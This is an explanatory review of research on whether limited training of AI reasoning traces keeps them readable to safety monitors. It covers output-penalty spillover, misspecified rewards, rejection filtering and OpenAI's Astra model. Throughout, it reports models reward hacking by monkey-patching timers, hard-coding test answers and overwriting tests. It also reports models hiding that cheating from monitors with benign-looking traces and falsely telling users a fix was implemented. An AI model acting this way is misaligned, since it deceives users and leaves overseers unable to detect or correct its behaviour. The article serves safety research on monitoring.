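# Limited training of AI reasoning traces, and whether it keeps them monitorable

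## How training reaches a model's reasoning, and why developers hesitate to grade it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The output is whatever follows the trace, such as an answer, a program or a command to a computer. Older chat models wrote something similar when users told them to think step by step. Reasoning models differ, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), because developers train them to write a trace first, and the training in effect searches for the traces that most help the model reach a high-scoring answer.

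Most traces are in ordinary language, so a second model can read them. A monitor is a model that receives a trace, an output or both and judges whether there was misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers.

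But training also shapes the trace. A developer who rewards innocent-looking traces may get them regardless of what the model is doing, while a developer who never trains the traces gives up money, polish and some safety techniques. Several limited methods are compromises between the two, such as rewarding only a trace's style or having another model paraphrase it. Whether the traces remain informative to a monitor under these methods depends on how training affects them.

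### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects worked examples and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model becomes more likely to write what the examples contain. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 examples per task, each with a question, a trace and an answer. One variant paired questions about binary strings with traces about calendar dates and kept the correct answers. The aim was to train a model, without any reward, to write about calendars while it works out the string internally.

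Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples, only a way to score attempts. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out a common version. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question (eight in their experiments), each with a trace and an output. A reward function scores every output. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each attempt's own score,

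A_i = R_i − mean(R),

and shifts the weights so that attempts with a positive A_i become more likely and attempts with a negative A_i less likely. If two of eight programs pass a test worth one point, the average is 0.25, so the two successes get +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. The shift applies to every word of an attempt, including the trace, although the reward function looked only at the output. Whatever the model happened to write on its way to a rewarded program, it becomes more likely to write again.

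Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. One of the coding tests that Guan and colleagues ran shows why the trace matters for catching it. They gave models programming tasks with impossible requirements, such as a running time that no legitimate solution could achieve, so a model that passed the tests must have cheated. In one trace, the model looked for a way to trick the test and wrote that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". Monkey patching means replacing part of a program while it runs, in this case the clock that times the solution. In another attempt, the model hacked the tests and told the user that it had implemented the fix, but its trace contained nothing like that remark. A user who saw only the message and the passed tests would have no reason to suspect cheating.

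### The case for grading traces, and the case against

If a monitor can spot cheating in a model's trace, developers can penalise the model each time it does. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, penalising "bad thoughts" led to obfuscation, meaning that the models kept misbehaving but wrote benign-seeming traces that no longer revealed it.

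In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. They rewarded it for passing two visible tests, and again when a monitor reading its trace saw no cheating. A third, hidden test caught programs that hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. The model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to get past the monitor and cheated more again. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on some cheating programs to make sure it would find the exploit, so the timing doesn't show when this would happen in ordinary training. The order of events is still worrying, because a developer who stopped looking at step 400 would have concluded that the monitor-based reward worked.

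Industry advice is accordingly cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to traces. The qualifiers "all else equal" and "strong" leave room for some training of traces, which developers have reasons to want.

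The most obvious temptation is to penalise length, because every word of a trace takes computing time, but longer traces are generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger model reasoning briefly and be much easier to monitor, though it used more computation and sometimes performed slightly worse. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or money a developer gives up to keep traces monitorable.

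Showing traces to customers also creates pressure to clean them up, because muddled or embarrassing passages then count as product defects. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum does not recommend that companies publish internal traces. It also suggests that developers might reject a change to the algorithm that adds a little capability but makes traces much harder to read, which would mean giving up some performance to keep traces readable.

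Developers can have safety reasons to grade a model's reasoning. Process supervision, a proposed safety technique in which a grader judges the steps of the reasoning as well as the result, may require training the trace. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that future research could show process supervision to be the right choice even where it degrades monitorability. So a blanket rule against training traces isn't obviously the safe option, and the details of each method matter.

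### Four routes to the trace

Optimization pressure is any influence of a score or selection rule on the model's weights. It affects the trace most directly when a grader reads the trace, as in the Python experiment. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both exposed traces to graders by accident.

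A grader that reads only the output can still change the trace, because the weight update affects both and habits the model learns for its outputs can carry over. This side effect is called spillover. Guan and colleagues argue that without direct pressure on the trace's style or content, a model has no incentive to keep relevant information out of it, but they call the boundary between output and trace porous.

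Traces also affect later models when developers use them as fine-tuning data. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model may inherit unmonitorable traces from its predecessor. Auditing the new model's reward functions would not reveal the problem, because it arose when the earlier model was trained.

Selection among finished outputs is easier to overlook. In expert iteration, a developer samples many attempts, discards those that a filter rejects, and fine-tunes the model on the rest, including their traces. This changes the weights in much the same way as giving a reward of one to every attempt kept and zero to every attempt discarded, even though the code contains no reward function. Guan and colleagues note that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for training models to reason about safety rules, includes a single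 step of expert iteration that selects on the content of traces. They list it among the things that could cause obfuscation. If the filter only stops bad outputs from reaching users, and the remaining outputs are not used for training, the weights do not change.

### Three questions to put to every method

A training signal can depend on what the trace says or only on its form. A penalty for mentioning a cheat depends on content, while a reward for correct grammar depends on form and gives the model no direct reason to leave a fact out. But grading only form doesn't fully protect the content, because a length limit also concerns form, and a model that runs short of space has to leave something out.

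Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs of trace and task rewards into aligned, orthogonal and in conflict, as Zhou and Tao (2026) report in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. The impossible speed test illustrates all three. No honest program can pass it, so a model can earn the task reward only by tampering. A trace reward for explaining how the program gets past the test is aligned with the task reward. A trace reward for writing in English is orthogonal to it, because a truthful trace can be in English or another language. A deduction for any mention of tampering conflicts with it, because a model can then earn both rewards in full only by tampering and leaving that out of its trace, which makes the trace untruthful. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing its discussion.

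Whether the trace reward conflicts with the task reward depends on the loopholes in the task as well as on the wording of the trace reward. The same penalty would do little harm if nobody could cheat the tests, but developers rarely know in advance which tests can't be cheated.

A monitor's low suspicion score is some evidence of good behaviour as long as the score stays out of training. Once the model trains against it, the score may fall for other reasons. Zhou and Tao demonstrated this with a penalty that never judges the wording of a trace. In their coding environment, models usually cheated by writing the visible test's expected answer straight into the program. A model can settle on this cheat at once, so they penalised a trace if the model could already produce its final program from the trace's opening part. The median suspicion score ended at zero in all six runs with this kind of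 penalty, but hacks made up at most 16% of the final programs in three of the runs and at least 88% in the other three. The hacking models had learned to open with generic planning and filler and to bring in the cheat afterwards. The sample is small, and Zhou and Tao claim only that the score could not be used to tell the outcomes apart.

### Omission and encoding

A monitor can miss a model's reasoning through omission, when the model doesn't write the relevant reasoning down, or through encoding, when the reasoning is in the trace but in a form the monitor doesn't understand. Guan and colleagues make this distinction between missing and illegible information, and add that some omissions are harmless. A model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work. Encoding also depends on the monitor, since one that knows no French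 can't understand even a candid trace written in French.

Liu and colleagues separate the causes further. In internalised reasoning, the model computes the answer inside the network while the trace contains filler. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has its answer before the trace contributes anything, and the text justifies that answer afterwards. In both cases the trace omits how the model reached its answer. In encoded reasoning, the text carries the needed information through a private convention, such as a codebook for numerals. Liu and colleagues tell these apart by measuring how probable the model's original answer remains after they remove the trace, replace it with an irrelevant one of equal length, or paraphrase it. If removing the trace makes no difference, the model didn't need it. A large drop after a faithful paraphrase suggests that the exact wording was carrying a code.

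So far, the models researchers have studied seem mostly to omit reasoning. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for traces that made its later actions hard to predict, it mainly wrote less, and some traces shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". They thought a hidden code was unlikely but couldn't fully rule it out. The distinction matters for remedies because paraphrasing a trace may break a code but can't restore reasoning the model never wrote.

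### Measuring monitorability

Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of misbehaving samples that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent samples that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent samples that it doesn't flag.

A different approach is to grade the trace directly. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a model to score legibility (how well a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output). The scores are independent, so a complete trace in the wrong language can get zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

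Neither score measures whether the trace agrees with the answer, which matters for interpreting the Python experiment. Anwar and colleagues scored their final models on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility was at the maximum whether or not they had rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor. Coverage was 0.81 without that reward and 1.67 with it, even though the reward had made the monitor less accurate. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to describe honest solutions more fully without using them. High coverage is therefore weak evidence of monitorability when a model has been trained against a monitor.

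OpenAI's tests instead check whether a monitor's predictions come true, and Guan and colleagues built three kinds. Outcome-property tests, such as the impossible coding tasks, check whether the monitor detects behaviour that can be established from the output alone. Process tests use problems with few known solutions. For example, a model that correctly computes the speed of a muon must have used one of a handful of results from relativity, and the monitor has to find one of them in the trace. Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.

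They summarise the results in a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right 99% of the time on both guilty and innocent samples scores 0.98. That last score stays the same however rare the misbehaviour is, which is why this metric is preferred to the common F1 score. F1 combines the share of guilty samples that are flagged with the share of flags that are correct. The same 99% monitor has an F1 of 0.99 when half the samples are guilty and about 0.66 when one in a hundred is. Models cheat at different rates, so comparing them by F1 would mix up how often a model cheats with how visible its cheating is.

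Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may pick the hinted answer without using the hint. Guan and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the model guesses at random, choosing the hinted option 25% of the time. When the hint is present, the model follows it in 80% of attempts and guesses in the rest, so it chooses the hinted option 85% of the time. The measurable effect is 60 percentage points, and 60/85 is about 71%, so a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets the maximum recall score. But the hint caused 80/85 of those answers, or 94%, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the cases where the model used the hint and still get that score. The adjusted score multiplies this lenient recall by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for samples with the hint and one for those without.

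Chance can also distort the score. One intervention test seemed to show monitorability falling late in a large training run, on questions where the model had a motive to answer wrongly on purpose. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The model had largely stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, and the test was counting ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use some of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the rest to compute the score.

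Averages can also hide a real loss. In another OpenAI experiment, Guan and colleagues penalised a model for discussing three specific topics in its trace, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks but not on the other 12 evaluations, perhaps because the topics seldom came up in the training data. Without the coding tasks in the suite, the drop would have gone unnoticed.

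## What happens to the trace when only the output is graded

Output-only grading is the baseline for every limited method, because letting a score reach the trace is a needless risk if keeping graders away from it works just as well. After its 2025 experiments, OpenAI recommended training only against monitors that see outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) tested that advice and found that traces could still stop revealing bad behaviour.

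### Two ways for an output penalty to reach the trace

Suppose a developer gives a model a task reward T for a correct answer and a penalty P, zero or negative, when the output contains something unwanted, such as a mention of a leaked answer. Neither depends on the trace. Write q for the question, c for the trace, o for the output and π for the probability that the model assigns to a text. For a single attempt, training moves the weights in the direction

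(T + P) × [∇log π(c | q) + ∇log π(o | q, c)].

This is the policy gradient. ∇log π(c | q) stands for the change in the weights that would make this trace more likely, and ∇log π(o | q, c) for the change that would make this output more likely after this trace. Subtracting the group's average score, as most versions do, changes the numbers but not the structure. Multiplying out the penalty gives two terms, and each is a route to the trace:

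P × ∇log π(c | q) (conditional spillover)

P × ∇log π(o | q, c) (parametric spillover)

Conditional spillover arises because the output depends on the trace before it. Suppose the model always answers correctly, which earns one point, but loses the point if its output mentions the leak. Half its traces discuss the leak openly, and 80% of the outputs that follow mention it. The other half are reticent, and 20% of the outputs that follow mention it. Open traces then earn 0.2 points on average and reticent ones 0.8. The overall average is 0.5, so open traces are 0.3 below it and reticent ones 0.3 above. Training therefore makes reticent traces more common, even though no grader reads them. If the model learned to keep its outputs clean after any trace, both kinds would earn the same and this term would average out to zero.

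Parametric spillover can occur without such a link between trace and penalty. The second term should change only how the model writes outputs, but the same weights also produce the trace. An adjustment that makes the model less likely to mention the leak in its answer may make it less likely to mention the leak anywhere. The strength of this effect depends on how much of the network the two kinds of writing share, which can't be determined from the formula.

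Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each kind of spillover. "Mind and face", proposed by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model, the mind, to write the trace and another, the face, to read it and write the output. The parametric term then updates only the face. But the mind still gets more reward when its traces lead to clean outputs, so conditional spillover remains. Reward targeting deletes the conditional term, so the task reward updates the trace and the output while the penalty updates only the output. With a single model, parametric spillover remains. Only combining the two remedies prevents the penalty from affecting the weights that produce the trace, and this requires a second model.

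### Three test settings

The researchers trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and averaged the results over ten runs. They also applied the output check to the traces, but never trained on the trace score. If the trace score fell while the model kept solving the task in the same way, the trace had become less revealing.

In the terminal setting, an eight-billion-parameter model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer through a checking script. The correct answer was random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it in the script. The researchers penalised outputs that mentioned reading the script, using a word search in some runs and a language model judge in others. The model still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, but its traces discussed reading the script less often. The two mitigations together removed this spillover completely and kept the reward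 high.

In the algebra setting, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised if its output contained the derivative written out in full. The written-out derivative disappeared from the traces too. Using both mitigations together restored most of it at the same reward. This result is harder to interpret as concealment, because the prompt included examples of a method that never requires writing out the derivative, and a model that had really switched to that method would also leave it out of the trace.

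In the last setting, a four-billion-parameter model answered questions with randomised answers, which again were given away only by a hint in the prompt. When penalised for mentioning the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less in its traces. With either mitigation alone, the traces still revealed the model's use of the hint, but the reward was lower. With both, the reward fell almost to zero. The Pareto improvement claimed in the paper's abstract, a gain in monitorability without a loss in performance, therefore holds in only two of the three settings.

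*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025), an earlier version of this work by the same group, reported similar terminal experiments with a four-billion-parameter model. In response, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed several caveats that bear on how far the work generalises. The cheat was so easy that it probably needed little or no reasoning. The model could have learned something specific to the one task used. The researchers had designed the penalty to cause obfuscation, and had made honest success impossible. He also noted that the judge's score for openly discussing the cheat in the trace had fallen only from about 0.32 to about 0.13, while the pass rate had dropped by 11 percentage points. Perhaps obfuscation was uncompetitive, or the penalty had partly worked.

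Luke Marks agreed with the caveats but answered the last point with a run four times as long. The trace score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. A single run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the lost performance was temporary. The later paper tested more settings, which also answers the complaint about a single task. Shah's point about easy cheats still stands, and Drori and colleagues accept a similar point, that the model did not need to write down the reasoning that disappeared.

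### Does the habit carry over to new tasks?

Hadida and colleagues (2026), whom Yan and Hewitt cite on monitor pressure, tested whether a model that learns to keep quiet about one kind of cheating stays open about others. They used Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters. In each of four multiple-choice datasets, the prompt leaked a reason to choose a particular answer: a grader's scores, the user's opinion, a narrow set of tests that a faulty program passes, or a benefit to the user from a corrupt choice. The model was instructed to ignore the leak but rewarded for following it.

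Each run trained on three of four datasets, with 800 ordinary questions mixed in, and held out the fourth for testing. In a fifth dataset, never used in training, users expressed dangerous false beliefs about medicine. An overseer model penalised disclosure of the cheating. In some runs it read the trace, and in others it read only the summary that the trained model wrote for the user afterwards.

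When the penalty was on the trace, models kept cheating on the held-out tasks, but the monitor flagged almost none of their traces. When the penalty was only on the summary, models also cheated on unseen tasks, including the medical one, and their traces didn't disclose it. If this happens in ordinary training, a developer can't protect traces in important domains by using output penalties only in unimportant ones.

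The size of the effect is less certain. The published curves show the clearest of four runs. In the summary-only runs, the overseer did not see the trace, but the reward included a term for its length, so the trace was still graded in part. The researchers also rewrote the held-out questions without the formatting that had marked the leak during training. For the larger model trained with a penalty on its traces, obfuscation then carried over to two of the four held-out tasks. A model could cheat on any of the tasks without writing a trace.

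### When the reward itself is wrong

A trace can also give a monitor no warning even when no grader penalises disclosure. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point and gave them identical prompts. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a misspecified reward that favoured different behaviour.

In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, and the misspecified reward favored responses that exceeded it. In the judging task, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and the reward favored scores that put Google's Gemini above Anthropic's Claude. In the coding task, the reward favored programs that passed some of the tests but failed others. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, with three runs of each. The table gives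 the range across the three models.

| Task | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | g-mean² for predicting a hack | g-mean² for identifying the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Judging | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 | 0.01–0.26 |

The averages were 0.13 for predicting a hack and 0.17 for identifying the reward. Both were below the 0.25 expected from flipping a coin, mainly because the monitor flagged only 18% of hacking attempts. A more capable monitor scored only about 0.1 higher than a weaker one on either measure. The monitor saw the instructions and the trace but not the output, and anyone who saw the output could have counted the words. The scores therefore show that the traces gave little warning, but not whether a monitor that also saw the output would have caught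 the cheating. In real training, though, a developer may not know which property of the output to check.

The traces mostly discussed what the prompt asked for, while the outputs followed what training had rewarded. A simple explanation is that a model can learn to overshoot a word limit or prefer one company's answers without having to reason about it in words. Spillover from a disclosure penalty can't be the cause, because there was no such penalty. Anwar and colleagues also observed obfuscation under a task reward alone.

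The prompt didn't have to openly contradict the reward either. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score for predicting a hack in the length task barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. They also gave the original traces to an untrained model, which then exceeded the limit about as often as it did with traces that explicitly stated the rewarded goal. So the traces did affect length, for instance by listing many topics to cover, but the monitor often failed to recognise this.

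Their remedy, reward description training, tries to put the missing goal into words. Another language model compares high- and low-scoring outputs from the first training run and proposes descriptions of what earns a high reward. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward. They then restart training with the description in the prompt for half the attempts, and train the model to produce the same traces and outputs without it. The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and the average score for predicting a hack rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

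The models still hacked 79% of the time, compared with 87% before, so the method can expose a bad reward but doesn't fix it. It also raised false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task. No grader scores the traces, but the developer deliberately changes their content, so the method isn't pure output-only grading.

### What OpenAI saw in its largest training runs

The experiments described so far used small models or artificial rewards. Guan and colleagues studied training closer to normal practice, repeatedly testing early versions of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max during reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied no direct pressure to the style or content of the traces during this training. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed mostly level, apart from a notable drop in the middle of the Codex Max run.

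These changes largely followed the length of the traces. Over o3's training, monitorability fell on three artificial tests. Two were sets of multiple-choice questions with hints, where it probably fell because the model had started writing shorter traces. The third was the test of deliberate wrong answers, and OpenAI later attributed that decline to noise.

Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at this scale, but they stress that they studied only two runs. They also expect such training, in principle, to teach models to compress their reasoning, particularly if developers penalise length. Their runs can't isolate spillover because there was no matching run without output penalties.

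OpenAI's later experience with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, was less reassuring. At release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical safety report on the release, monitors that saw only the trace did worse with Astra at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter traces, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed in three test environments when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, but it persisted in two others.

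Astra was also much better than Sol at following instructions about how to write its trace, such as using only lowercase letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and considers it undesirable, because a model that can shape its trace on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor. Astra's controllability increased markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models.

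OpenAI is "fairly confident" that direct grading put no significant pressure on Astra's traces, which would otherwise be an obvious explanation for the decline in its monitorability. OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A recommendation is weaker evidence than an audit, especially after the accidental grading that Redwood Research reviewed. Still, if OpenAI is right about Astra, the model's monitorability declined with nearly output-only grading.

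### What could reconcile the results

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to earn the reward may explain much of the disagreement. Small models can read an answer from a script or favour a company without a written argument. The frontier runs presumably included many problems that the models could solve only by reasoning at length, so the output reward itself encouraged written reasoning. Drori and colleagues consider their results consistent with earlier work in which obfuscation did not seem to appear when the task required the trace.

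Astra fits this account. When OpenAI prevented it from writing a trace, it completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. If so, output-only grading protects the trace on fewer tasks as models improve, even when the training procedure stays the same. OpenAI found that controllability and the ability to work without a trace rose together, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

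Astra's design complicates the comparison. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it uses looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between written words. The experts Fortune describes worried mostly that other companies would take the technique further. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't account for the change in controllability, though that assurance doesn't directly cover the shorter traces. An outside commentator, in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suspects that the architecture is more relevant to the loss of monitorability than OpenAI claims.

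The studies also measured different things. Drori and colleagues checked the traces for the property they had penalised in outputs, whereas OpenAI averaged over a broad set of tests. OpenAI's experiment with three penalised topics showed that an average can hide a loss limited to a few topics, so spillover of that kind could have gone unnoticed in o3 or Codex Max.

In a comment on lukemarks and colleagues' note, Tomek Korbak, another safety researcher, said he expected spillover to shrink with larger models and more training in reasoning. The misspecified-reward study did not test spillover, but it gives little reason to rely on size, since its 120-billion-parameter model was not clearly more monitorable than its 20-billion-parameter one.

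Drori and colleagues recommend that developers train frontier models in settings built to produce spillover, and test the mitigations there. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and studies what affects it. To separate the effects of spillover from those of growing ability and architecture, it would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the output penalties.

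## Using the monitor only to reject outputs

Output-only grading still changes the weights that produce the trace. A developer can avoid even that by using the monitor only to decide which outputs to deliver. The monitor reads the model's trace and output and gives a suspicion score before the system delivers the output. If the score is too high, the system blocks the output, asks the model for another attempt at the same prompt, or sends the case to a person. The weights stay the same whatever the score, so training can't teach the model what the monitor looks for.

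This protection lasts only while the monitor's verdicts don't affect later training. Developers let them affect it when they reuse outputs the monitor accepted as training data, compare models by how often a monitor flags them, or revise their training when too many flags appear.

### How far rejection can shift the outputs

Suppose the system redraws until the monitor accepts an attempt. Write p(y) for the probability that the model produces attempt y, trace and output together, and a for the acceptance rate, the share of attempts that the monitor accepts. An acceptable attempt can come up on the first draw, on the second after one rejection, and so on, so the system delivers it with probability

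q(y) = p(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = p(y)/a.

Attempts that the monitor rejects get probability zero. The result is the model's original distribution conditioned on acceptance. If the model originally had probability a of producing an acceptable attempt, each acceptable attempt becomes 1/a times as likely, so their relative proportions don't change.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average of ln(q/p) over the delivered attempts. For each of these attempts q/p is 1/a, so the divergence is −ln a. It is about 0.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the monitor accepts 97% of attempts, and 0.69 nats if it accepts half.

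The system could instead draw a fixed number of attempts, n, and deliver the one with the lowest suspicion score. Researchers commonly gave the divergence of this best-of-n method as ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 0.64 nats for n = 4. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the selector prefers one of them. With four draws, the true divergence is 0.46 nats. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many draws the system makes. This limit equals −ln a for an acceptance rate a of one half.

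Both methods can only pass on something the model has already written, so they can change the mix of behaviours but can't create a new one, such as a private code that the model never used before. Redrawing makes a rare behaviour at most 1/a times as likely. Best-of-four makes it at most four times as likely, because the behaviour has to appear in one of the four attempts to be delivered. Best-of-four can still do harm within that limit. If a certain kind of cheat always got the lowest suspicion score, its share of outputs would rise from 0.2% to about 0.8%.

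What matters is the acceptance rate for the particular prompt. Suppose a model cheats on every attempt at a programming task that no honest program can pass, and nine out of ten of its traces contain an admission. A monitor that rejects 95% of the admitted cheats and 20% of the others accepts 12.5% of the attempts. Redrawing until one is accepted then takes eight attempts on average and always produces a cheat, with no admission in the trace in 64% of cases. It's safer to limit the number of redraws and send the prompt to a person after several rejections.

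The formula also assumes that every draw starts from the same prompt. If the system gives the model the reason for a rejection, or if an agent can see its blocked action in the record of its work, the next attempt comes from a different distribution. The model may then adapt within the conversation even though its weights haven't changed.

### What gets past the filter

Consider a model that misbehaves in 2% of its outputs. The misbehaviour is stated in the trace for 1.8% of outputs and unstated for the other 0.2%. The monitor again catches 95% of stated misbehaviour and 20% of unstated misbehaviour, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent outputs. These rates are invented, but any monitor that relies on the trace will do worse when the misbehaviour isn't stated there. The rates give the following numbers for 10,000 outputs.

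| | Written | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 9,800 | 98 | 9,702 |
| Misbehaviour stated in the trace | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Misbehaviour not stated | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 10,000 | 273 | 9,727 |

About 0.26% of the accepted outputs are bad, roughly an eighth of the original rate. But the unstated share of the misbehaviour has risen from 10% to 64%, because the filter removed most of the misbehaviour that was easy to see. The model's weights are the same, so its tendency to conceal misbehaviour hasn't changed. An auditor who looked only at delivered outputs could easily mistake the rise for obfuscation.

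### When accepted outputs train the next model

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a new model on the accepted outputs, the new model reproduces their mix exactly, and the same monitor filters its outputs. An unstated case is 16 times as likely as a stated one to pass each round of filtering (80% against 5%). The ratio of unstated to stated misbehaviour therefore rises from 1:9 to 16:9 after the first round and 256:9 after the second, when about 97% of the remaining misbehaviour is unstated.

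Total misbehaviour keeps falling, to about 0.14% of outputs after the second round. Even the unstated kind becomes slightly rarer, because the monitor catches some of it. But while the monitor caught 87.5% of the first model's misbehaviour, it would catch 47% of the second's and only about 23% of a third's. Nobody has penalised a trace in this example, yet nearly all the remaining misbehaviour is the kind that traces don't reveal.

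A task reward can turn this slow decline into growth. Suppose the developer keeps only attempts that pass both the monitor and the task's tests. Unstated cheats always pass the tests, so the 80% that get past the monitor survive. Suppose also that honest attempts pass the tests 35% of the time, which is about the solve rate at which cheating broke out in the experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The ratio of unstated cheats to honest attempts then grows 2.3-fold each round, whereas with the monitor alone it would fall by about a fifth. Unstated cheats start at 1 for every 490 honest attempts and outnumber them after eight rounds, if the honest success rate stays the same. The cheats would stop gaining only if honest attempts succeeded more than about 81% of the time.

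Wong and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that runs the tests. The model wrote no trace, so the monitors worked on outputs only. In some runs, they dropped flagged attempts from the weight update instead of penalising them. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activations for signs of cheating. When flagged attempts were penalised, the model learned to shift its activations so that the probe no longer recognised its cheating. Dropping the attempts prevented this completely, but in some runs the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had been unable to recognise from the start. With language-model judges as monitors, dropping flagged attempts had no benefit.

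The difficulty of the problems also mattered. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent honest success gives the model behaviour other than cheating to learn from.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, gave their monitor a known blind spot. An eight-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression and return both its solution and a test to check it. The reward depended only on whether the solution passed that test. The monitor recognised tests that accept anything, but not tests where the model had removed the rule against reusing a number. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the cheats that the monitor recognised disappeared, but the model removed the rule in about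 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. The researchers report that filtering out flagged attempts also fails.

Their alternative adds two sets of weights to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only one set, which the developer deletes after training. Cheating fell to nearly zero, including the kinds the monitor couldn't detect. The reward never includes the monitor's verdict, but the verdict still determines which weights change, so the method does more than reject outputs.

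### Clean labels and suspicious traces

A perfect monitor would not fully solve the problem. *Steering RL training*, an earlier study that Engels and Nanda advised, used the same loophole and dropped every attempt that the true labels marked as cheating. Cheating still rose slowly to 0.9%, compared with about 79% in runs without intervention. The model still overwrote the tests in some attempts that also solved the problem, and the filter let those through because the solutions were correct. Penalties based on the same labels kept cheating at about zero.

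Imperfect filters also caused problems. In one run, a probe eventually rejected more than half of the attempts. That left few for each weight update, so the cheats the probe missed had more influence.

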